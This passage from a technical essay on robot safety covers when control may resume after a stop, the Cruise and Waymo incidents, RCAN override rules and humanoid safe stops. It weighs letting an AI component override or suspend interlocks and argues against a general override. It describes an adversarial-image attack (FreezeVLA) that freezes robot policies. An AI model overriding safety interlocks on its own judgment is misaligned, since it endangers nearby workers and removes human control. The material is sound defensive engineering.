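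SOTER's guarantee depends on accurate information about the robot's state. The drone example also assumes that every obstacle is stationary and known in advance, and that there is no wind. Under those assumptions, the smaller set protects against a bad controller, but it can't protect a person the sensors have missed.

There are other ways to set a stricter condition for return. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* uses a ratio. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), control returns only when

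$$V(x) \le \alpha c, \quad \text{where } 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here $V(x)$ grows with the square of the state's distance from a stable point, and $c$ is the value of $V$ at the edge of the safe region. If $\alpha$ is 0.64, the state must be at most 80% of the way from the stable point to the edge in any direction, because $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

A system can also require the safe controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. With a dwell time, a single reading of 1.5 meters would not be enough to restart the warehouse robot. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli similarly recommends that systems "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." An attacker who could restore full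 permission with one moment of clean data could control when a weapon was allowed to fire.

Not everyone treats the return threshold as a safety requirement. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the condition for returning control is a rule of thumb that does not affect safety and serves only to prevent frequent switching. Part of the condition is

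$$h(x) \ge m\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

In the warehouse example, $h$ would be the distance beyond the 1.0-meter limit, $\dot h$ its rate of change, and $m\eta$ the time the robot should be able to run before it has to stop again. If a person is walking toward the robot at 1 m/s, the robot needs a separation of 1.5 meters to run for half a second and 3.0 meters to run for two seconds. If the person is standing still, this part of the condition lets the robot resume at just 1.0 meter, so a fixed gap would still be useful.

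Resuming too early is harmless if the monitor can always detect the danger again and the safe controller can still prevent it. But if the robot resumes because its model of its surroundings is wrong, the monitor may not trigger a second stop.

### When a stop may end by itself

A collaborative robot, which shares a workspace with people, might stop dozens of times a shift because someone reached for a part. A manual reset each time would add little safety if a reliable sensor could confirm that the person had moved away. Frequent resets could also teach workers to press the button without looking.

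ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, allowed robots to resume automatically in two situations. A robot that stopped because a person entered the shared workspace could resume once the person left. A robot that monitored its distance from people could resume when they moved away, provided it kept at least the required protective distance. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires more generally that an automatic restart must not lead to a hazardous situation.

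All four steps still apply when the robot restarts without human involvement. A safety-rated scanner confirms that the worker has left, and the protective stop clears because the engineers chose not to latch it. The AI component then receives new sensor data, and the safety controller issues a new permission under a rule that the engineers approved in advance. Commands issued before the stop should remain invalid, however short the stop was.

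If a worker could be out of the scanner's view, the stop should latch until someone has checked the area. The stop should also latch after a fault or collision, because the event may have damaged the sensors or put a person where the sensors can't detect them.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A robotaxi in San Francisco moved again after a collision because its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. Cruise (2024), the General Motors subsidiary that operated the car, commissioned an investigation and filed the findings with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes.

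A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which was driving itself. The Cruise car struck her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her but began moving again at 1.83 seconds, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent traced this second movement to the car's collision detection system. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors had a clear view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, and the system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, the car began a maneuver to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error caused the software to reject its position as a stopping place.

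The car stopped the second time because its software detected what it treated as a wheel fault, not because it recognized a person. The woman's legs resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the initial contact. Without that fault, the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 meters).

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the investigation's findings and argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote assistance staff before it moved again. The staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A ten-second hold would have given them time to connect first, but only a latched stop would have kept the car still until they understood what had happened.

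The car was stationary for less than a tenth of a second at its first stop. That might not have counted as a halt under the measure Zhou and colleagues used for their robot, which required the speed to stay low for a set time.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. This strengthens the case for a latched stop, since checking the car for broken parts would not have prevented the second movement. Correcting the collision classifier would address this particular error, but holding the car after any collision with a possible pedestrian would also cover unanticipated errors. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

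On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement at a meeting the day after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials, but that connection problems affected several of the meetings and employees did not point out the dragging. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It also found that Cruise kept giving the media and the public incomplete facts about the collision, even after obtaining the full video.

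Cruise paused all its driving operations in the United States, recalled its software and accepted the investigation's conclusions. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. The Department of Justice and other federal agencies also opened investigations or inquiries. Quinn Emanuel attributed the permit suspension to how Cruise had dealt with its regulators, so the collision alone does not account for these losses. In December 2024, General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

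## Who may override a safety function, and may an AI do so?

A person may replace the AI component's command, which leaves every safety function working, or suspend an interlock, which removes a protection. An AI component could also override a person. It might reject a command to move, which has the same effect as a stop and does little harm if the rejection is a mistake. It might replace a command, for example by braking when a remote driver steers toward a rack. Or it might request that the safety controller suspend an interlock because it estimates that moving is safer than standing still. If that request is a mistake, the robot could injure someone the interlock was protecting. Rejecting a person's command to stop would be at least as dangerous.

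### Manual modes and the enabling switch

Technicians have to work close to live robots to teach them new positions or find faults. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* warns that some safeguards may be inactive in manual mode. It also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than during normal operation. Robot standards therefore replace the inactive safeguards with other restrictions.

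The technician must first select the mode. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 calls for a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, and allows only one mode per position. A technician who takes the key into the robot cell knows that nobody can use it to switch the robot back to automatic. Access codes may replace the key, but a code stored on the AI component's computer would let software change the mode.

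The standard has separate requirements for manual operation at reduced speed and at high speed. Reduced speed means at most 250 mm/s, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), by Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee. OSHA gives the same figure, based on the 2012 US standard. If a technician takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 12.5 centimeters in that time, and one moving at 2 m/s travels 1 meter.

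The technician also holds an enabling device, usually a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch completely before the middle position works again. Holding the switch permits motion but does not start it.

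According to IBF Solutions, the enabling function results in a protective stop and has a default rating of PL d or SIL 2. In one accident that OSHA describes, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. One possible cause was that the worker's teach pendant had no enabling device.

The remaining danger is that someone else starts the robot. ISO (2025) lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions, and IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, reports that the new ISO 10218-2 has a clause on local control, remote control and single point of control. While the technician controls the warehouse robot from the pendant, a start command from the planner, the fleet server or a remote supervisor must have no effect, but stop commands from any of them must still work.

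In another accident in OSHA's manual, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. OSHA suggests that nobody had properly locked the power supply off, and notes that turning on the power should not make a robot move. A planner that automatically retries failed tasks could send a start command just as unexpectedly.

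### Muting, bypass and defeated guards

Muting suspends a safety function for part of the normal cycle. Suppose a light curtain protects the opening through which a conveyor brings pallets into a robot cell. Two extra sensors detect a pallet by its length and direction, and the system ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed. A person walking through should not trigger both sensors in the right order, so the curtain still stops the robot.

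If the power fails while a pallet is in the opening, the pallet blocks the light curtain and the conveyor can't restart. Many muting systems have an override for this case, which suspends only the curtain's safety function so that the conveyor can move the pallet out. A worker who can see the opening holds down a key switch, and the conveyor runs only while the worker holds it and only for a limited time.

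A bypass with no such limits is much more dangerous. Someone might tape a magnet to a door switch so that it always registers a closed door, or wedge an enabling switch in its middle position. In 2006, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, estimated from a survey that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. The figure comes from respondents' estimates, not inspections, and covers one industry two decades ago, but it suggests that defeating protective devices can be an ordinary part of work.

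Workers usually bypass a guard because it gets in the way of the job. A machine may have no suitable mode for clearing a jam or watching a tool, so workers disable the door switch to do these tasks. OSHA also names time pressure as a source of hazards, because rushed workers can overlook safety functions and not notice where their colleagues are. It describes overfamiliarity as the most common problem, because workers who know a robot well put themselves in dangerous positions.

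A permission gate that rejects many harmless commands would create the same motive to bypass it. A supervisor who has to restart the warehouse robot fourteen times a shift because of false alarms may ask an engineer to widen the limits. Giving people a legitimate way to do the task usually works better than adding another warning sign. The new ISO standards take this approach with the normal stop. IBF Solutions says this should reduce misuse of the emergency stop for tasks such as ending a shift.

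Employers can also detect changes to a robot's safety settings by monitoring their checksum, as OSHA suggests. The checksum is a short number computed from all the settings, and it changes when someone alters one of them. Monitoring it would reveal a raised speed limit but not a magnet used to bypass a door switch.

### RCAN's conflicting rules

RCAN's *Safety Invariants* takes the strictest position on overrides. No remote command may bypass the robot's own safety checks, limits or emergency stop state, whatever the sender's role. Even a CREATOR, the highest human role, can't disable the stop that follows a lost network connection. These rules take precedence over every other section of the specification.

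Yet RCAN's *Role-Based Access Control* lists "safety override" among the CREATOR's permissions. RCAN's *Message Type Reference* offers a way to reconcile the two. Its "safety_overrides" field marks a configuration update that changes the robot's safety limits, and only a CREATOR may send such an update. On this reading, a CREATOR may change a limit but may not suspend the check that enforces it.

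Changing a limit can have the same effect as suspending the check. Suppose a CREATOR reduces the distance at which an obstacle triggers an emergency stop from 0.3 meters to 0.01 meters. The check still runs, but the robot hits the obstacle before it can stop. The invariant protects people only if the robot also has outer bounds that no remote user can change.

RCAN's message reference defines the thresholds for confidence checks as constants set at compile time, so no role can change them through a configuration update. However, RCAN's *Safety Architecture* describes the same thresholds as settings in the robot's configuration file. RCAN also provides a setting that turns off the watchdog, the timer that stops the robot when the AI component becomes unresponsive, but strongly discourages its use in production.

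The role hierarchy creates another problem. Each role inherits the permissions of those below it, so M2M_TRUSTED, the role for fleet software, would inherit the CREATOR's safety override. RCAN explicitly denies M2M_TRUSTED any authority to bypass safety, but a programmer who implemented the inheritance rule without this exception would give fleet software the override.

Under RCAN, a robot obeys an emergency stop from any sender. But *RCAN Protocol*, an overview from OpenCastor, the project that implements RCAN, puts "Emergency stop, safety overrides" in a single access level above motor control. A developer who followed this literally would have to either deny many people the stop or give them the override too. The two permissions should be separate, so that everyone can stop the robot but only the few people who need the override have it.

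Clearing the stop is meant to be harder than triggering it. RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody* recommends proof that the operator is physically near the robot. The operator can, for example, scan a code on the robot or use a phone whose Bluetooth signal indicates a distance of less than about 5 meters. The resulting token is valid for 300 seconds and works for one clear command. Owners can make this proof compulsory for clearing the stop, but it is never required for stopping the robot. The proof shows only that someone is nearby, and that person may not have looked behind the robot.

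The message format weakens this asymmetry. Stop, resume and clear commands all use the same message type, SAFETY, which skips the queues. RCAN also requires a robot to honor safety-priority messages from other robots immediately, and gives the emergency stop as the intended case. If software applied that rule to the whole message type, another robot could clear a stop as easily as trigger one. To prevent this, the software has to check the command in each message and give priority only to stops.

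RCAN uses the name "Protocol 66" for the protocol through which a robot reports its safety features, while OpenCastor's *Safety & Protocol 66* uses it for a rule that any incoming command must cancel the robot's background work within 100 milliseconds. OpenCastor says nobody can disable this rule. Users can, however, set the consent requirement for physical actions to "none", though OpenCastor advises against this for physical robots.

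Some of these conflicts probably arose because the pages date from different versions. The specification is at version 3.2.2, while the pages on roles and invariants are labeled 2.1 and 1.3. For industrial robots, RCAN's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Alignment* states that no RCAN provision overrides a safety requirement in the ISO standard.

### Should an AI component be able to suspend an interlock?

The strongest argument against letting an AI component override an interlock is that the interlock matters most when the component's picture of the scene is wrong. If the planner misses a worker behind a pallet, the same mistake can make the interlock seem unnecessary. Permission to override would then remove the protection in the cases that require it. It would also give attackers a reason to feed the model false information about an emergency.

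The argument in favor is that standing still can be dangerous. If the arm has pinned a worker against a rack, a protective stop may keep the worker trapped. The ISO and EU rules on emergency stops already allow for this by protecting the release of trapped people and permitting certain safeguard movements. The disagreement is over who may decide that such a movement is needed, and how much freedom that decision should give the robot.

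A general override is hard to justify when the emergencies that require it are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 protective stops occurs in an emergency where the robot has to move. The AI component recognizes 90% of these emergencies and wrongly detects one in 1% of ordinary stops. For every 10,000 stops, it would on average use the override correctly 0.9 times and incorrectly about 100 times, so fewer than 1% of its overrides would be justified.

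A better detector would help, but even with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, about half of the overrides would be wrong. Limiting what the robot can do after a mistaken detection is therefore more promising than trying to make detection nearly perfect.

### A recovery motion with fixed limits

Engineers could approve a specific recovery motion in advance. For a warehouse robot that has stopped after a collision, the rules might be:

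- The arm may retrace the last 10 centimeters of its path, at no more than 50 mm/s. The motion takes at least 2 seconds.
- It stops at once if the measured force rises above a set limit, and afterward it stays stopped until someone resets it.
- A person beside the robot must hold an enabling switch throughout.
- The AI component may request the motion, but it can't choose the path or change the limits. The safety controller checks the conditions and carries out the motion.

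These rules don't require a general right to override. The safety controller has switched to a different set of limits, which it still enforces. If the AI component requests the motion when nobody is trapped, the arm backs up slowly for 10 centimeters and stops.

Reversing the arm can still cause harm. It may pull along a worker whose sleeve has wrapped around the gripper, or hit someone who has moved into the space the arm just left. The force limit and the person holding the switch reduce these risks, but a worker alone in the aisle would have to wait for a second person to help. Engineers could let the robot back away without a second person, but they would need evidence that its sensors can detect which direction frees the trapped worker.

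The Cruise collision shows why the limits must be tight. The software misclassified the impact and therefore started a planned maneuver, during which the car dragged the pedestrian. A pre-approved motion is safe only if it remains tolerable when the robot has misclassified the situation.

Some emergencies will not match any stored motion. For these, an ISO clause covers moving a robot without drive power. On many arms, a person can release the brakes and push the joints by hand, although an unsupported arm may drop when its brakes open. Someone who can see the trapped worker and hear whether the movement hurts can then decide on the spot how to move the arm.

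The stored motion and the manual release together meet most of the need for motion in an emergency. A general AI override would help only when no stored motion fits, no person can help, and the AI component correctly interprets a situation its designers did not foresee, and it is unwise to rely on a learned model under those conditions.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. A warning alone may not be enough, because a pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn.

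The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It acts only when the aircraft has almost no room left to recover. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and returns control to the pilot when the danger has passed. The pilot can cancel the maneuver with a switch on the control stick.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Fighter pilots have to fly low as part of their work, and they would soon switch off a system that kept pulling up unnecessarily.

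During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS pulled it up, and the pilot recovered. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Such counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, which is fairly easy when an unconscious pilot is diving toward the ground.

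The Auto GCAS record supports letting a machine replace a person's command in a narrow emergency, but not letting a learned model suspend an interlock, because Auto GCAS follows fixed rules, performs one kind of maneuver and suspends no other protection. It resembles automatic braking on the warehouse robot.

Robots also lack some of the conditions that make the system work. The terrain below an aircraft is mapped and doesn't move, and the air above is usually free. A robot arm in a crowded aisle has no direction that is almost always safe, and the people around it move. The pilot can cancel a mistaken pull-up, but a worker pinned by the arm may be unable to reach any button. A recovery motion for a robot therefore needs a shorter range and more checks than the F-16's pull-up.

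### How well do people review requests?

A common compromise is to let the AI component request an exception, which a person must approve. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the person notices the rare request that should be refused.

Research on visual search gives reason for doubt. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

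The effect matters for a robot that often requests approval. If a person had to approve all 480 grasps in a warehouse shift and 1% were dangerous, an approver who missed 30% of the roughly five dangerous requests would let through about 1.4 per shift. Suppose the permission gate could handle most of the harmless requests automatically, so that the person saw only ten requests, including the same five dangerous ones. With a miss rate of 7%, about 0.34 dangerous requests would get through per shift.

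These figures apply a laboratory result to a different task, so they suggest the direction of the effect but don't predict its size. The remedy is also disputed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that volunteers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that volunteers still missed many rare targets in a harder, more realistic search, even when they could correct their answers. A pause of a few seconds between approval and movement might therefore catch a slip of the finger, but not a hazard the approver never noticed.

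In a 2006 review of computer systems for prescribing drugs, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But people who often see irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss the next one without reading it.

An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. If 99% of requests are safe, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will have almost the same rate. A site could measure the difference by occasionally inserting simulated requests that the reviewer should refuse, as airports do with false images of weapons in baggage scanners. The system would have to block these requests from reaching the motors even if the reviewer approved them.

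Before approving a request to suspend an interlock, a remote reviewer should see the interlock's own sensor data and a live view that does not depend on the planner's labels, because a description written by the AI component can repeat that component's errors. If the live view doesn't show the whole area around the robot, someone has to check the area in person before approving the request.

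## When does stopping cause harm?

A needless stop can cause harm when a robot falls over without power, or when a driverless car stops in front of an ambulance. The case for letting an AI component stop a robot at any time assumes that a needless stop only wastes time, which is roughly true of a wheeled robot in an empty aisle but not in these cases.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

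A humanoid robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a safety controller cuts the power, the robot may fall onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. The system in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) instead switches to a fallback controller, which keeps the robot balanced while bringing it to a "minimum-risk condition", such as standing still.

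Stopping is safe only from some states. A robot with both feet on the floor can usually stop, but one leaning far forward in midstride may be unable to stop without falling. A learned monitor therefore predicts whether the fallback controller could stop the robot safely from its current state. The monitor can help avoid a stop at a bad moment, or trigger one early, before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely.

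*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a similar system for the Unitree G1 humanoid. A learned policy brings the robot to a stable stand, and two estimators predict whether it still can. If they predict that it can't, the system switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement to soften the fall. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions and failed from about 6,500. The false-positive rate was 3.89%. If a "positive" is a prediction that the robot can stop, the estimators were wrong about roughly one in 26 of the states from which it couldn't.

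These failures change the calculation that justified stopping the warehouse robot at every alarm. There, a missed hazard was 99 times as bad as a needless stop, and an alarm had a 7.5% chance of being genuine. Suppose a humanoid gets the same alarm, and cutting its power has a 10% chance of causing a fall as harmful as a missed hazard. The expected losses are then:

| Response to the alarm | Expected loss |
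|---|---|
| Keep moving | $0.075 \times 99 \approx 7.4$ |
| Cut the power | $0.925 + 0.10 \times 99 \approx 10.8$ |
| Controlled stop that fails 3.6% of the time | $0.925 + 0.036 \times 99 \approx 4.5$ |

Cutting the power is now worse than ignoring the alarm, but a controlled stop is better than either. The AI component can therefore keep its permission to request a stop at any time, as long as the safety controller determines how the robot stops. However, the stop policy in this system is itself learned, which makes it hard to give a safety rating.

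### The missing standard

ISO is still writing ISO 25785-1, its safety standard for industrial robots of this kind. ISO describes them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. According to the project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover these robots because the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not address industrial sites. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, adds that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing.

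In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the committee was aiming to publish in about May 2028, citing Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. She said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and that the three-year schedule was fast for a standard. By June 2026, the committee was reviewing a draft.

The standard's scope excludes homes, medical robots, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It also excludes the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. Until the standard is published, manufacturers have to work out a humanoid's safe state largely through their own risk assessments.

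### Loads and patients

A robot that stays upright can still drop what it is holding. A box that falls 1.2 meters lands at about 4.9 m/s, nearly twenty times the speed limit for an arm in reduced-speed manual mode. Engineers can use a gripper that closes by spring force and needs power only to open, so a power cut leaves the load in place. But if the gripper has closed on someone's hand, the spring keeps it trapped.

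A surgical robot may stop while it has an instrument inside a patient. Holding still gives the surgeon time to look, but it may not be safe for long. If the instrument is pressing a blood vessel closed, releasing the vessel could cause bleeding. If the instrument is pulling on tissue, holding it rigidly could tear the tissue when the patient breathes or moves. The surgical team needs a way to hold, release or withdraw the instrument after a stop, and a plan for finishing the operation without the robot. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a halted surgical procedure among the possible harms of robot inaction, although its experiments did not involve surgery.

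### The Waymo stall in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis got stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars responded to a blackout. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

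A queue like this can grow quickly. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, 40 in total. At the usual ten requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait five minutes. Staffing for average demand fails because a single event produces all the requests at once.

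The stalled cars blocked people who were responding to the same emergency. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually.

The authority also states that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports a Bay Area fleet of just over 800 cars. The authority's figure probably counts stops rather than taxis, since GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

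Waymo paused its service that evening and directed its cars to pull over and park. The city's mayor had been texting the company about blocked streets, and Waymo's chief executive replied that, given the congestion, "pull over may be best at times", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told reporters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote workers would shorten the queue for help, but they would not help a car that had lost its connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo chose to reduce the need for help by giving its cars more information about power outages, so they can cross dark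 intersections more decisively.

A permission gate needs a default action for when it gets no reply. Acting without approval defeats the purpose of asking, but waiting in an intersection can block an ambulance. Where possible, the robot should send its request before it enters a place where waiting is harmful, and move out of the way if no answer arrives in time. Moving out of the way needs exceptions too, since a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

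### Similar stops in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some passengers on an elevated ring road were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

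A later Chinese account, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. This triggered a "minimum risk" strategy that stopped the cars where they were, and several vehicles rear-ended stopped taxis. As of early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes, although passengers could hail its taxis again in some outer districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If iFeng's explanation is correct, the cars followed their rule for a lost connection, and the rule was wrong for a fast road. A draft mandatory Chinese standard would require a car's own system to respond appropriately when remote assistance fails.

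In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. In a letter, it told developers that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that they should focus on fixing the problem. In one such incident, on 1 March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin. According to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*, police trained for this situation moved the car without much delay.

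A vehicle can stop in a bad place even when its operator has prepared for the conditions. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused service when streets flooded. One of its cars still blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

### Needless stops

In a factory, a needless stop usually interrupts only the robot's own work, but someone may have to enter the robot's workspace to clear the stop. Each visit exposes that person to injury from other machines or from a mistaken restart. Frequent visits also give workers a reason to disable the monitor.

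The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a robot with safety rules so restrictive that hazards could not harm the operator. The robot stopped all movement whenever an unexpected action occurred. The time needed to restore the work cell varied considerably, depending on when the robot stopped. In the simpler cases, the robot waited for the operator to confirm that the problem was solved, then continued its remaining tasks.

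If any monitor can stop the robot, an attacker who can fool one monitor can keep the robot from working. This weakness is acceptable for most robots, because an attacker who could prevent a stop would be more dangerous, but it is less acceptable when the robot is blocking a fire exit.

### Frozen policies

An attacker can also make a robot inactive without triggering a stop. Wang and colleagues showed that a subtly altered camera image can make an action policy stop producing movements and ignore further instructions. In tests on three policies and four sets of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average, and the rate for individual policies ranged from 59.8% to 95.4%. A single altered image often worked with many instructions.

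The attack required full access to each policy's parameters, so these success rates don't show how often an outsider could freeze a robot whose parameters are secret. However, the three policies were open-source, and manufacturers who build on open models can't rely on secrecy.

A frozen robot may look like one that has stopped safely, but its control system is in a different condition:

| | Commanded stop | Frozen policy |
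|---|---|---|
| Why the robot is still | The safety controller has stopped it | The policy outputs no movement |
| Permission to move | Withdrawn | Possibly still in force |
| What an operator sees | A stop and its cause | Possibly an idle robot or a finished task |
| What can restart it | A new permission, after a reset if the stop latched | A change in the policy's output |

The last difference could injure someone. Suppose a worker sees that the arm has been still for several minutes and walks over to inspect it. If the worker steps in front of the camera and hides the altered image, the policy may start moving the arm again without a reset, because no stop ever occurred.

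A timer outside the policy can reduce this risk. If the policy holds a lease on the arm but makes no progress for, say, five seconds, the safety controller withdraws the lease, brings the robot to a safe state and alerts an operator. This turns the freeze into a protective stop, which should latch because its cause is unknown. The timer has to measure progress with the robot's joint sensors and the task record, since a frozen policy may signal that the task is complete. Planned waits, such as holding a part while glue sets, need their own time limits.

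### Choosing how to stop

In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes that engineers approve an exit state for each point at which a robot might lose its authorization, because a physical action can't always stop halfway without creating a new risk. Existing designs may already define some of these exit states, but engineers need to check that they cover the whole task.

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or hazard. If a lease expires while the warehouse robot is lowering a tote, the robot could have a few seconds to finish. If someone's hand is under the tote, the robot must stop lowering it at once. The safety controller therefore needs as inputs both the reason permission ended and the phase the task has reached.

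A robot can have several grades of stop. The mildest might finish the current step and then hold still, a stronger one would brake at once under power, and the strongest would remove power. The Spot robot has a simple version of this, with three stop levels. A stop request from an AI component could start with a mild grade, while a person's emergency stop or a safety-rated sensor would trigger a stronger one.

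Some robots have to make a short movement even during an emergency stop, such as the step that keeps a humanoid from falling. People may reasonably object to a robot moving after they press the button. The movement therefore needs fixed limits, like the recovery motion for a trapped worker, and a controller separate from the AI component has to perform it. Otherwise, continuing the task could be justified as "finishing safely".

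Engineers can also reduce repeated stops without ignoring any stop request. Suppose the AI component stops the warehouse robot three times in ten minutes and no other sensor confirms a hazard. The safety controller could honor the third request, then allow the robot only to drive slowly to a parking space, provided the controller's own sensors show that the route is clear. The AI component would get no new lease until someone had found the cause. The limit applies to restarts, so a genuine fourth alarm would still stop the robot.

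### A humanoid carrying a box

Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid carries a 10-kilogram box from a shelf to a bench. To estimate whether it can stop without taking another step, engineers can treat it as a weight balanced on a leg of constant height. A robot moving at speed $v$ can come to rest only if its feet provide support at a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

ahead of its center of mass, where $h$ is the height of that center and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

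If $h$ is 0.9 meters, the square root is about 0.30 seconds. Without the box, the robot's toes reach 15 centimeters ahead of its center of mass, so it can stop without taking a step at speeds up to about 0.5 m/s. Holding the box 35 centimeters in front moves the combined center of mass forward by 5 centimeters, unless the robot leans back. This leaves 10 centimeters of support in front and lowers the highest speed at which it can stop without a step to about 0.33 m/s.

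A robot walking at 0.8 m/s needs support 24 centimeters ahead to stop, so it has to take another step. If the step takes half a second, the robot travels roughly 40 centimeters before it can stand still. That is too far if a person is 30 centimeters away, so the safety controller has to slow the robot earlier.

The safe response to an ordinary protective stop changes as the task proceeds:

| Phase | Response |
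|---|---|
| Reaching for the box on the shelf | Stop the arms and keep balancing |
| Lifting the box, with part of it still on the shelf | Lower it back if the space below is clear; otherwise hold it |
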